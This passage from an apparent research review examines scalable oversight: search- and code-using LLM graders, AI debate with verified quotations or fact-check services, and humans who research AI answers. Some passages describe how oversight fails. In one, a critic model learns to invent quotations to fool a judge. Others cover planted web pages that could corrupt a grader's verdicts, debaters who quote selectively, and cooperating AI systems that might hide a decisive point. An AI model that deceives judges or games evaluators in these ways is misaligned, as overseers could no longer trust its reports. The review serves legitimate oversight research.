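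| Questions (GPT-3.5 marking its own answers) | Wrong answers accepted from memory | Wrong answers accepted with search | Right answers accepted from memory | Right answers accepted with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (ambiguous) | 71% | 26% | 86% | 83% |
| FreshQA (recent events) | 68% | 22% | 86% | 81% |
| HotpotQA (needs several facts) | 78% | 30% | 94% | 70% |
| Natural Questions (real Google queries) | 84% | 49% | 96% | 85% |
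| TriviaQA (trivia) | 74% | 42% | 93% | 90% |

Search improved this grader's results only because it accepted fewer wrong answers. It also accepted fewer right answers on every set, and on HotpotQA the share of right answers it rejected rose from about 6% to about 30%. For example, the model was asked which tournament a co-star of Michelle Yeoh had won several times. It correctly answered that Donnie Yen had won a wushu tournament, but the grader found no page that confirmed this and marked the answer wrong. Someone who mainly wants to keep wrong answers out may accept this trade-off, but even with search the grader still passed about half of the wrong answers to Natural Questions.

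GPT-4's labels are imperfect, so Badshah and colleagues also had three graduate researchers mark the AmbigQA and HotpotQA answers against the reference answers. When GPT-4o-mini marked its own answers, its agreement with the majority of the three rose from a kappa of 0.375 to 0.701 on HotpotQA and from 0.38 to 0.91 on AmbigQA. Weaker graders also improved but ended lower. For example, GPT-3.5's agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.41 when it marked its own HotpotQA answers.

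### How much comes from the search itself

A grader that calls the model ten times might do better than one that calls it once, even if its web searches find nothing. Badshah and colleagues tested several intermediate versions on answers written by GPT-4o-mini. The figures are each version's agreement with the human majority, measured by kappa.

| How the verdict is reached | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
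|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini from memory, one verdict | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini from memory, majority of ten verdicts | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Three different models from memory, majority | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One search, then a verdict | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search with summary and comparison | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Repeated voting without any evidence produced a good part of the improvement, and on AmbigQA three models voting from memory did almost as well as one model with a single search. Comparing a full search loop with a single verdict from memory therefore overstates the search engine's contribution. The evidence still matters, because no version without it came close to the full loop.

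The quality of the search engine also mattered. When the researchers switched from their usual engine to Tavily, a single search on HotpotQA gave a kappa of 0.36, no better than grading from memory. Three rounds with Tavily brought it back up to 0.67, presumably because the grader could notice that its results were poor and try again. But performance fell in the fourth round, which Badshah and colleagues attribute to redundant and irrelevant material building up in the grader's notes.

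They also read 100 cases in which the searching grader disagreed with the human majority. In 32 of them, the grader found accurate evidence but reasoned badly from it. In 23 it misunderstood the question, in 15 it found too little evidence, in 13 it relied on memory and made something up, and in 7 it handled conflicting sources badly. One question asked when the new Royal Liverpool Hospital opened "before redevelopment". The correct answer was 1978, but the model's answer was 2022, the year the rebuilt hospital opened. A better search engine would not have helped, because the grader found both dates. It also noted that 2022 did not fit the question, but accepted that answer anyway.

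### Tools for choosing between two answers

Developers often want to know which of two answers is better, rather than whether a single answer is right. For this task, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a judge that first assesses whether a tool would be useful for each answer. It can check facts on the web, run code or check arithmetic, and it considers the results when choosing between the answers. If no tool looks useful, an ordinary judge without tools makes the choice. The fact-checking tool adapts SAFE, an earlier system that splits a long answer into separate claims and searches for each one. Like SAGE, it relies on the model to interpret the search results and has no separate check on the sources.

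To test the judge on long factual answers, the researchers had a model write 100 pairs of answers and put one to three false facts into one answer of each pair. The judge was correct if it chose the other answer. GPT-4o with a simple instruction to pick the better text chose correctly 63% of the time without tools and 81% with them. A more elaborate instruction, which among other things told the judge to write its own answer first, brought GPT-4o to 78% without tools and 80% with them, a difference of two pairs. A developer who tried only the simple instruction would have missed that a better prompt gives most of the same improvement without tools.

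Three human annotators chose correctly about 77% of the time when they expressed a preference and called 18% of the pairs ties. They were not experts, so the judge's higher score is weak evidence of how it compares with careful fact-checkers.

Tools helped most with judging code. The researchers took 310 competition programming problems and paired each existing correct solution with a failed attempt by GPT-4. With the elaborate instruction but no tools, GPT-4o picked the correct program 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. With tools, it did so 72% of the time. GPT-3.5, a much weaker judge, improved from 31% to 71%, nearly matching GPT-4o. Findeis and colleagues suspect that the judges without tools preferred GPT-4's programs because the style resembled their own. If so, much of the gain came from running the programs instead of judging them by style, and it might be smaller when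 both programs have the same author.

The results on mathematics were mixed. One test used 116 school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, and paired the correct answer with GPT-4o's wrong one. The tool-using judges agreed with the answer key only about 56% of the time. They beat some of the plain judges, but the plain judge with the elaborate instruction did better than all the tool-using ones. A judge that misreads a word problem can write code that confirms its misreading. On another set of 483 mathematics problems, tools raised the same plain judge's score from 88% to 93%.

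The researchers also found two wrong entries in the answer key for the 116 school problems. In both cases the tool-using judges consistently chose the correct answer and were marked wrong. Two cases are too few to change the result.

Without tools, GPT-4-class judges chose correctly more than 97% of the time on simple programming tasks, and adding tools lowered their accuracy by up to 9 points. According to Findeis and colleagues, the likely cause is noise from the system that runs the code. When a judge is nearly always right, a tool can correct few mistakes, but a confusing result could mislead the judge on any of the many tasks it would otherwise get right.

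On general chat and safety questions, which the tools were not built for, accuracy fell by no more than about two points. The system passed 74% of these cases to the ordinary judge. The researchers read 30 cases from this group in which the judge had used a tool and chosen wrongly. In 18 of them, the judge was also wrong without the tool. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For instance, when given two answers to a dangerous request, it checked their facts and preferred the more accurate one to the one that refused. These proportions may be different for factual questions or code, which the tools were built for.

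Findeis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with a search engine and a code interpreter but without the step-by-step procedure. It did no better than GPT-4o without tools on any of the four datasets they tried, and with the elaborate instruction it often failed to give its verdict in a usable form.

### Training a judge to run code

A judge may do badly with a tool because it has never learned when and how to use it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with TIR-Judge, a small judge that can write and run short Python programs. In one example, a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words about eucalyptus trees. A judge without tools gives the word count as 392 and passes the poem, while one that counts with a line of code gets 321 and fails it.

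Giving a model code execution without further training did little to improve its accuracy. In the benchmark used, each question has one answer known to be correct and another known to be wrong. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chose correctly 65.5% of the time without code and 65.7% with it. When the same model scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them, access to code lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7%. The drop was largest on questions about following precise instructions, such as word limits, where accuracy fell from 57.4% to 34.0%, even though counting by program ought to help most on these questions.

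Xu and colleagues then trained the judge itself with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns to repeat what earns a reward. An attempt earned the full reward if the verdict was correct, the format was right and the code ran without errors in at most three calls. A correct verdict with faulty code or a faulty format earned a tenth of that. On safety questions and general requests for help, the judge got the full reward only if it did not run code, so that it would learn not to use the tool when it didn't help.

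After training, the 8-billion-parameter judge was correct 75.7% of the time on the same benchmark, ten points more than the untrained model with the same tool. That improvement combines the effects of the tool and of training on about 26,000 examples of better and worse answers. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without code execution. The judge with code execution was more accurate on reasoning and following instructions, but slightly worse on chat and safety.

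Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more capable model, gained something from the tool without this special training. Its score for comparing answers on the benchmark rose from 74.8% to 78.0%, and its score on the instruction-following part rose from 75% to 84%. On five other benchmarks it stayed about the same or did slightly worse, with the largest fall, from 93.4% to 90.1%, on a general test of judging. The difference between Qwen and Gemini suggests that results from older or smaller graders may understate how much a model with more practice using tools would gain. Those results may also overstate the gain on facts that a newer model already knows. These experiments can't show which effect would be larger in a current frontier grader.

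### Searching only when unsure

If search helps a grader on some answers and hurts it on others, the grader could search only when its memory is unreliable. The two-threshold grader in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (August 2026) does this. It gives no verdict if its confidence is still too low after searching, and its thresholds limit how often the verdicts it does give are wrong.

With *p* as the model's probability for "True", Badshah and colleagues define the uncertainty as

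U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If *p* is 0.95, U is about 0.20 using natural logarithms. If *p* is 0.6, U is about 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69 at even odds. U is low whenever the grader is sure that the answer is right or sure that it is wrong.

To set the thresholds, the researchers run the grader on a calibration set of questions with known answers and try many pairs of values. For each pair, they count how many verdicts the grader would give and how many would be wrong. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so they judge each pair by an upper limit for the true rate, calculated with 95% confidence. Suppose the developer wants at most 20% errors. If a pair yields 500 verdicts and 80 are wrong, the observed error rate is 16% and the upper limit is about 19%, so the pair passes. If 90 are wrong, the observed rate is 18% but the upper limit is about 21%, so the pair fails.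 Among the pairs that pass, the researchers choose the one that gives the most verdicts.

A grader's *coverage* is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict. The table shows the coverage of Qwen3-8B as the grader, with errors limited to 20%.

| Questions | Answers by Qwen3-8B, memory only | Answers by Qwen3-8B, search when unsure | Answers by Llama 3.1 70B, memory only | Answers by Llama 3.1 70B, search when unsure |
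|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 8% | 48% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 22% | 47% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 27% | 47% |

Search let the grader settle many cases it would otherwise have left to a person. The gain was smaller on answers from Llama 3.1 70B, which is much larger than the grader, and scalable oversight is mainly about such cases. Tightening the error limit to 5% sharply reduced coverage. No combination of grader, answering model and question set had coverage above 21%, and most were close to zero.

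The researchers also report accuracy when the grader gives a verdict on every answer. Search improved it in all 32 combinations of four graders, two answering models and four question sets. The gains ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points. The largest came when Qwen3-8B graded its own answers to PopQA, where search raised accuracy from 44% to 88%. This is the most consistent evidence that ordinary web search helps a small grader with factual questions.

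In one of the paper's controls, Badshah and colleagues gave the grader the instructions for judging with search results but left the space for the results empty. On HotpotQA, with errors limited to 20%, coverage was 5% from memory, 57% with the empty space and 74% with real results. The retrieved evidence, to which the paper attributes the gain, therefore accounts for only about 17 of the 69 points on this question set. Perhaps the changed instructions, which tell the grader to rely on search results instead of its own knowledge, made it less willing to accept a claim it could not support. Asking the grader to reconsider its first verdict under the old instructions barely helped.

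The upper limit on errors holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the researchers chose the best of many pairs using the same calibration data. They report a stricter version that corrects for this. With Qwen3-8B as both grader and answering model, the correction barely changed coverage at the 20% limit on the easier sets, but cut it from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. The researchers consider the correction far too pessimistic, and without it, average error rates on the held-out test questions stayed within the limit. An "error" here means a disagreement with another small model that compared each answer with a reference answer, so that model's mistakes also affect the guarantee.

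### What the error limit assumes

The calculation assumes that the calibration cases and future cases are random draws from the same population. If the questions become harder, or a different model writes the answers, the thresholds may no longer keep errors below the limit, and the developer has to set new thresholds using new labelled cases.

Search results also change over time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their TriviaQA and HotpotQA searches about three months later and kept the old thresholds. On average, 47% of the top-three pages found by either search for a TriviaQA question appeared in both, compared with 40% for a HotpotQA question. The error rates stayed below their limits, and coverage moved by no more than about six points. Ordinary turnover seems to replace useful pages with others that are about as useful.

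Planted evidence would be different because someone would choose the new pages for their effect on the verdict. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 answers, gives a verdict on 820 and gets 148 of those wrong, an error rate of 18%. Someone then plants pages supporting 100 wrong answers that the grader had correctly rejected after searching. If the pages persuade the grader to accept those answers, 248 of its 820 verdicts are wrong, or 30%, while the developer still believes the rate is below 20%.

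Letting the grader give no verdict offers little protection against planted pages. This option catches cases in which the grader remains unsure, but a clear and relevant planted page would make it more certain, pushing its uncertainty below the second threshold. Recalibrating would help only if planted pages were about as common and as persuasive in the new labelled cases as in those the grader will meet later, and an attacker who acts after the calibration can prevent that.

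## Debate experiments in which the debaters or the judge can check facts

The graders in the previous experiments searched or ran code on their own. In a debate, the researcher must decide who gets the tool. If the debaters have it, they find the evidence and the judge sees only what they choose to show. A judge with the tool has to decide which few claims in a long transcript are worth checking. Researchers have tried both arrangements since 2023, along with debates in which nobody could check anything beyond the transcript. In these experiments, debaters could quote selectively or invent things, but nobody altered a source or planted a fake one.

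### Quotations that software confirms

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and one debater defended each. On every turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The platform highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew those words were in the story. Together, the two debaters could reveal about 1.8% of an average story per round.

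The judge decided when to stop, and earned a score of

log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who stopped at 80% after two extra rounds would score −0.42, and one who reached 90% after four would score −0.35, so the two further rounds would improve the score. Without the penalty for extra rounds, the debaters could continue until they had revealed the whole story, and the judge could just read it.

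Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In a consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges rarely had much idea beforehand which answer was right, since in 91% of debates they started out 45% to 55% confident in each. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues added the consultancies partway through the study. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

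Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Their debaters put quotations between special tags. A program labelled each quotation verified if it exactly matched text in the story and unverified if it didn't, and the researchers told the judge to trust only the verified ones.

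| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% (from an earlier study) |

Debate closed about 62% of the accuracy gap between a language model without access to the story and one with access. Human judges came close to the accuracy of readers who had the whole text. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model standing in for the judge rated highest. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies.

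The debaters still choose which passages the judge sees. Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. One mistake could have several causes. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Often the consultant quoted plausible passages and avoided those that would have proved it wrong. In 67% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly, and in 26% the right answer was hard to show by quoting at all. An opponent protects the judge from selective quotation only if it finds the passage that the other side left out.

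Language-model judges also sometimes believed unverified quotations after the researchers had told them not to.

Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. They note that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it. Something similar happened in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where a critic earned reward by convincing a judge that a mathematical solution was wrong. In one variant, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words. The critic learned to invent quotations from the solution and falsely claim that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims.

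The solution was part of the transcript, so a program like the one in the reading experiments could have exposed an invented quotation with one text search, but the training protocol doesn't include one. Allowing the solver to reply to the critic made the weakened judge more reliable, although the solver began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

### When the judge can already see the evidence

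Kenton and colleagues examined in 2024 how much these gains depend on hiding the text from the judge. They compared their reading tasks, in which the judge had no article, with mathematics, coding and logic tasks, in which the judge saw the same problem as the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to defend an assigned answer. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the article was hidden, but results were mixed when nothing was hidden. Elasky and colleagues conclude from this line of work that some of debate's success in the reading experiments comes from fetching evidence rather than from better checking of arguments.

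An overseer with its own search engine could find some of that evidence itself. The reading experiments may therefore overstate how much debate would help such an overseer, at least where the relevant material is short enough to find and read. They are more informative about cases where the judge can't realistically read the source, such as a very large body of records.

### A calculator for the debaters

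In a small experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues varied whether the debaters had a calculator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku debated both with and without one, while DeepSeek-V3 debated only without one because its tool calls were unreliable. The judge, GPT-4o mini, never had a calculator. The debates covered 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer.

The published results use a version of the agent score difference based on squared errors instead of logarithms. It simplifies to

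2 × (belief in the true answer when the agent argues for it − belief in the false answer when the agent argues for it)

Half of each published score is therefore the gap between how much the judge believed a truthful agent and how much it believed a lying one. That gap was only 14 to 18 percentage points in consultancy, compared with 68 to 71 points in debate. A judge who heard no arguments believed the true answer more than the false one by 62 points. Debate thus made the judge somewhat better at telling true answers from false ones than it was on its own, while talking to a single consultant made it much easier to mislead.

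These results don't show whether the calculator helped, because the summary gives one score for each protocol and doesn't compare agents with and without the tool. The calculator was also of little use on these problems. The model that wrote the wrong answers was told to avoid arithmetic slips, because the debaters might have calculators, and to use conceptual errors instead, such as reading "4 more than last time" as if last time had been the larger. In such a dispute, a calculator would confirm both sides' sums without showing who had read the question correctly. A fairer test would need disputes that depend on a long calculation or a simulation.

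### A judge with a few yes-or-no questions

In the 2026 experiment with fictional worlds, the judge had the tool. The author used a language model to write three page-long descriptions of invented continents, covering their politics, history and unsolved problems, and 106 questions about them. One question asks whether the Keth Blockade strengthened or weakened the economy of the Ossene Compact relative to a rival confederacy. The correct answer is that the blockade strengthened it, because the Compact was forced to learn to smelt iron, its iron output overtook its earlier bronze output, and the confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer is that the blockade weakened it, mainly because of the cost of the emergency and the confederacy's control of the passes.

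Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could both read the description, debated for three rounds. There were three debates per question, for a total of 318 transcripts. The judge, which could not read the description, was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Before deciding, the judge could ask a fact service whether the description supported a particular assertion. The service was another copy of the 70B model, instructed to reply "yes" if the description supported the assertion, "no" if the description contradicted it and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

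| Questions the judge could ask | 70B judge | 8B judge | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% | 318 |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% | 318 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% | 318 |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% | 318 |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested | 39 |

A judge with a few questions did worse than one with none. The 70B judge was wrong in 6 debates with no questions and in 28 with one, so at least 22 verdicts must have gone from right to wrong.

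The judge's strong starting point explains part of this. It began with 312 right verdicts and only 6 wrong ones, so even if the service had corrected all six, it would have done net harm if it changed more than one in 52 of the right verdicts to wrong ones. The 8B judge began with 59 wrong verdicts, so a service that corrected them all could have spoiled almost one in four of its right verdicts before doing net harm. In practice, the 8B judge also made more mistakes with the service than without it.

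The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions and wrongly with them, and found two main causes.

The first was a misleading answer from the service. In one case, a judge picked a true statement by the honest debater and asked whether the text said that the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text says that the Directorate paid and does not mention a dispute. The service answered "no", which went against its instructions because nothing in the text contradicts the statement. The judge then trusted the honest debater less because of two words that were irrelevant to the question. About 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes were of this kind.

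The second was a correct answer about something irrelevant. The judge asked about a true statement by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and took this as a sign that the whole argument was sound. In the blockade debate, a judge might learn that the confederacy kept control of the passes and side with the debater who had mentioned it. But the confederacy could control the passes and still lose ground to the Compact. About 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes came from this.

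A better fact service would reduce the first kind of error but not the second. The experimenter considers the misleading answers mostly a design flaw, and notes that the stronger judge was already less impressed by irrelevant facts. But people also misread fact checks and trust a speaker who gets a small point right, so more capable judges may still make these mistakes.

The evidence is limited because the models were old and small by late 2026 standards. Each question also appears three times, so the 318 debates contain less independent information than 318 debates on different questions would. For the 8B judge, the difference between no questions and one is only nine debates and could easily be chance. The 70B judge's increase in mistakes is harder to attribute to chance, because it judged the same transcripts in both conditions and its mistakes more than quadrupled.

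The perfect score with 20 questions comes from 39 debates. A judge with a true error rate of 1.9% would make no mistakes in 39 debates nearly half the time, so this result doesn't establish that 20 questions are better than none. But it suggests that the harm fades when the judge can check more of the argument. The experimenter proposed repeating the test with a better service, and with a judge that can question the debaters directly, but had used up the computing budget.

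### Checking a critic's claim by working it through

A judge can sometimes check a claim without any tool. Elasky and colleagues showed the judge programming problems and grid puzzles, each with a proposed answer. The critic, a copy of the stronger model, either agreed with the answer or gave a reason to reject it, such as an input on which the program would fail. The judge could trace the program on that input or take the critic's word.

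They measured accuracy with *macro-F1*, the average of one score for identifying right answers and another for identifying wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts and recorded whether the judge had done any reasoning of its own or only summarised what the others had said. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done some reasoning of its own.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
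|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge kept checking after the critic had spoken, but in the other two it checked less and treated the critic's opinion itself as evidence. The helpful critics were also clearly better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the other two had no real advantage. Five pairs are too few to tell whether the judge's checking or the critic's greater accuracy explains the difference. The gains came mostly from a drop of 7 to 10 points in the rate of false acceptances. For the first pair, the gain in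 macro-F1 shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

One critique was enough. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to the verdicts.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, makes the apparent checking look less reassuring. It compares judges' recall (the share of cases they identify correctly) when the critic was right and when it was wrong. For the first pair in the table, recall was 0.88 with a correct critic and 0.47 with a mistaken one. Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from judges "rubber stamping" a critic that is usually right. Some of the drop must reflect harder questions, since critics tend to get those wrong. But the judge in this pair had seemed to check its work in 98% of the reviewed debates that it decided correctly. It may have checked less when it was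 wrong, or written out a derivation and still been led by the critic's conclusion.

Readers of the update raised two objections. One was that macro-F1 can rise merely because a judge approves and rejects in more even proportions. Elasky and colleagues largely answered this by reporting that balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong ones, rose by 13 to 14 points for the same three pairs.

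The same reader said that a critic free to agree isn't really an opponent, and that the setup amounts to a more elaborate grader. This seems right, and it limits what the results imply about dishonest debaters. A critic that honestly tries to classify an answer makes accidental mistakes, while a deceptive one would choose claims that the judge is unlikely to check.

For the programming problems, if the critic names an input on which the program supposedly fails, a judge that can run code can try that input instead of trusting the critic. Findeis and colleagues found large gains from running code when a judge had to choose between two programs, and here the critic would already have done the hard part by finding the test.

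### People judging claims about the real world

Stories and puzzles have the advantage that judges seldom hold strong views about them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges who did hold strong views, either mainstream or sceptical, on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Only the AI advisers had reference sources. Judges who heard two opposing advisers did 4–10% better than judges who heard one. Debate improved accuracy by up to 15.2% on COVID-19 claims among judges with mainstream beliefs, and by 4.7% among sceptical judges. AI judges instructed to adopt human-like personas did better still, with 78.5% accuracy.

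Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also removed the sources. They told participants not to consult the internet, chatbots, books or anything else. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and neither had a source text that the judge lacked. The debates ran for three rounds, on questions from ten areas of science and technology that most people know little about.

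One debate concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The debater with the true statement said that the United States had restricted an existing market, and cited Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, so there was nothing to ban. A participant who had never heard of Concorde had only the debaters' confident assertions to go on, though a search would have settled whether the aircraft existed.

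Even so, debate improved accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 participants who judged the statement they had read about. About 21% changed from a wrong answer to a right one, and 4% changed from right to wrong. After consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

AI judges started with much more knowledge and gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (a drop that could be due to chance), and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks, which fits the reading experiments. A model that already knows about Concorde can learn little from the honest debater, but the dishonest one may still mislead it.

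The human judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is far below the 88% in the experiments with verified quotations, but the quotation check can't be credited with the whole difference because the experiments also differed in other ways. Khan and colleagues trained and selected their judges, and their questions had answers that careful readers of the story agreed on. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements without having experts verify them, and the false ones had to fit a consistent false picture of the whole subject. The result shows that people can improve by hearing both sides and still be wrong about two times in five when neither they nor the debaters can produce checkable evidence.

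### Partial and full checking

In the reading experiments, a judge that saw a few verified passages did much better than one that saw none, but in the fictional worlds, a judge that could verify a few statements did worse. The tasks and models differ, so the results can't be compared directly, but the way each tool checked claims probably matters. The quotation program looked for an exact match and had little to misinterpret, while the fact service had to interpret a statement and could get it wrong.

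The experiments also differed in who chose what to check. In the reading experiments, debaters who knew the whole story picked the passages, and each side had a reason to find the ones that hurt the other. In the fictional worlds, the judge picked the statements, though it knew less than anyone else about which of them mattered. Khan and colleagues offer some independent support for this explanation. They found that letting human judges question the debaters did not make the judges more accurate. The result surprised the researchers, since questions should let a judge pursue whatever they are unsure about.

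Newer designs try to take the choice of what to check away from the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the AI systems work together to reduce a complicated disagreement to a few simpler points that the judge can verify. It reports that judge accuracy improved by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. This leaves finding the decisive point to the systems, which have the most information, but it relies on their cooperation. If both systems were trying to get the same wrong answer accepted, they could agree on a harmless point and leave out the decisive one.

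*Tool-MAD* (2026) instead shows the judge the evidence itself. One debater retrieves passages from a fixed collection of documents and the other searches the live web. They answer separately, then revise their answers after reading each other's. If they still disagree after a set number of rounds, a judge reads the debate and everything they retrieved, along with a score for how consistent and relevant each side's material is. The judge can then check whether a source supports the claim a debater cites it for. If the debaters agree, the judge doesn't review the debate or the evidence. Agreement between a web search and a separate document collection is better evidence than agreement between two web searches, but it would not reveal an error that appears in both sources.

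With full checking, the judge reads the whole source or runs every relevant test, so a debater can't mislead it by choosing what to show. The language model was right 92.5% of the time when it had the complete story, against 76% with debate and verified quotations. But debate is meant to help judges that can't check everything, so a judge with full checking has much less need of it.

In the prime-counting game, one check is enough because the earlier moves guarantee that everything depends on the last number. The debates in these experiments aren't structured that way. Khan and colleagues note that their judges weigh a whole transcript, whereas in the original proposal the judge settles one small part on which the rest depends. A judge who confirms one sentence in a free-form debate still has to decide what follows from it.

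## Experiments with people who search before they judge

Carro and colleagues told their human judges not to look anything up. Other researchers have let people search the web before judging an AI system's answers or a news story. Searching often made people more likely to believe what they were checking, whether or not it was true.

### Twenty minutes of research per answer

In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers in Britain each judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants had any professional experience in these fields. One question gave two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 chose the first, on the grounds that its verb means "cry" and the other's means "scream".

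Participants moved a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They did this before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check each answer, such as what each Lojban verb means.

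After their research, participants with these questions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without searching would have scored 75%.

The research changed people's minds. Recchia and colleagues averaged participants' log-odds for the correct answer. For the group without research questions, the averages correspond to a belief of about 53% at the start, 63% after reading GPT-4's answer and 79% after the research. But people moved towards the correct answer largely because they moved towards GPT-4's answer, which was usually correct. When GPT-4 was wrong, their confidence in its answer also rose after the research. They still picked up some sign of its errors, since the odds they gave its answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right.

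The published paper graphs the results for right and wrong answers without giving percentages, but the overall score of 74% limits what they can be. If participants accepted 90% of GPT-4's right answers, they rejected only about 26% of its wrong ones. If they accepted 95%, they rejected about 11%. The research questions did not help them reject more wrong answers.

Searching for an error and finding none can reasonably raise confidence. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and searching exposes 10% of wrong answers and never makes a right one look wrong. If the search finds nothing, the chance should rise to about 77%, or to about 86% if searching exposes half of wrong answers. But a search that does expose an error should lower confidence sharply. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly will therefore, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers (measured in log-odds). These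 participants gained confidence in them, which suggests they gave too much weight to finding nothing.

The participants' own explanations fit this. One felt able to choose a wrong answer with complete certainty after finding nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another struggled to understand a legal question and sided with the AI because they thought it was usually correct. The searches were also a weak test of the AI's answers. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

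Recchia and colleagues also suspect that people became more confident in a conclusion whenever they confirmed a claim made in support of it. A wrong legal answer may contain many true statements about the law, and checking those would make it look better. In the first wave of the experiment, participants who finished early had to spend the rest of their 20 minutes checking claims in GPT-4's answer. In that wave, people with the research questions scored 72%, and the others scored 74%. The second wave had no such requirement and paid $15 for each right answer. The research questions did not measurably lower scores in that wave, but they still raised confidence in wrong answers.

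The extended version adds ten people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73% correct. Two of them got 43 and 42 questions right, more than any of the 106 main participants, and two others got 24 and 28. Ten people are too few for a precise average, but GPT-4's answers, which were right three times in four, seem to have added little to what people could find themselves.

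### Would experts have done better?

A lawyer or a surgeon might well have caught more errors. Recchia and colleagues accept this, and say their results apply only to the simple protocols they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general. For example, they did not test multi-round debate.

The participants lacked expertise partly by design, since scalable oversight is about overseers who are weaker than the system they check. But such an overseer can still know far more than these participants did. A specialist, for example, knows which database to search and can recognise a page that misstates the law. The experiment is therefore better evidence about non-specialists who check answers online than about professional reviewers.

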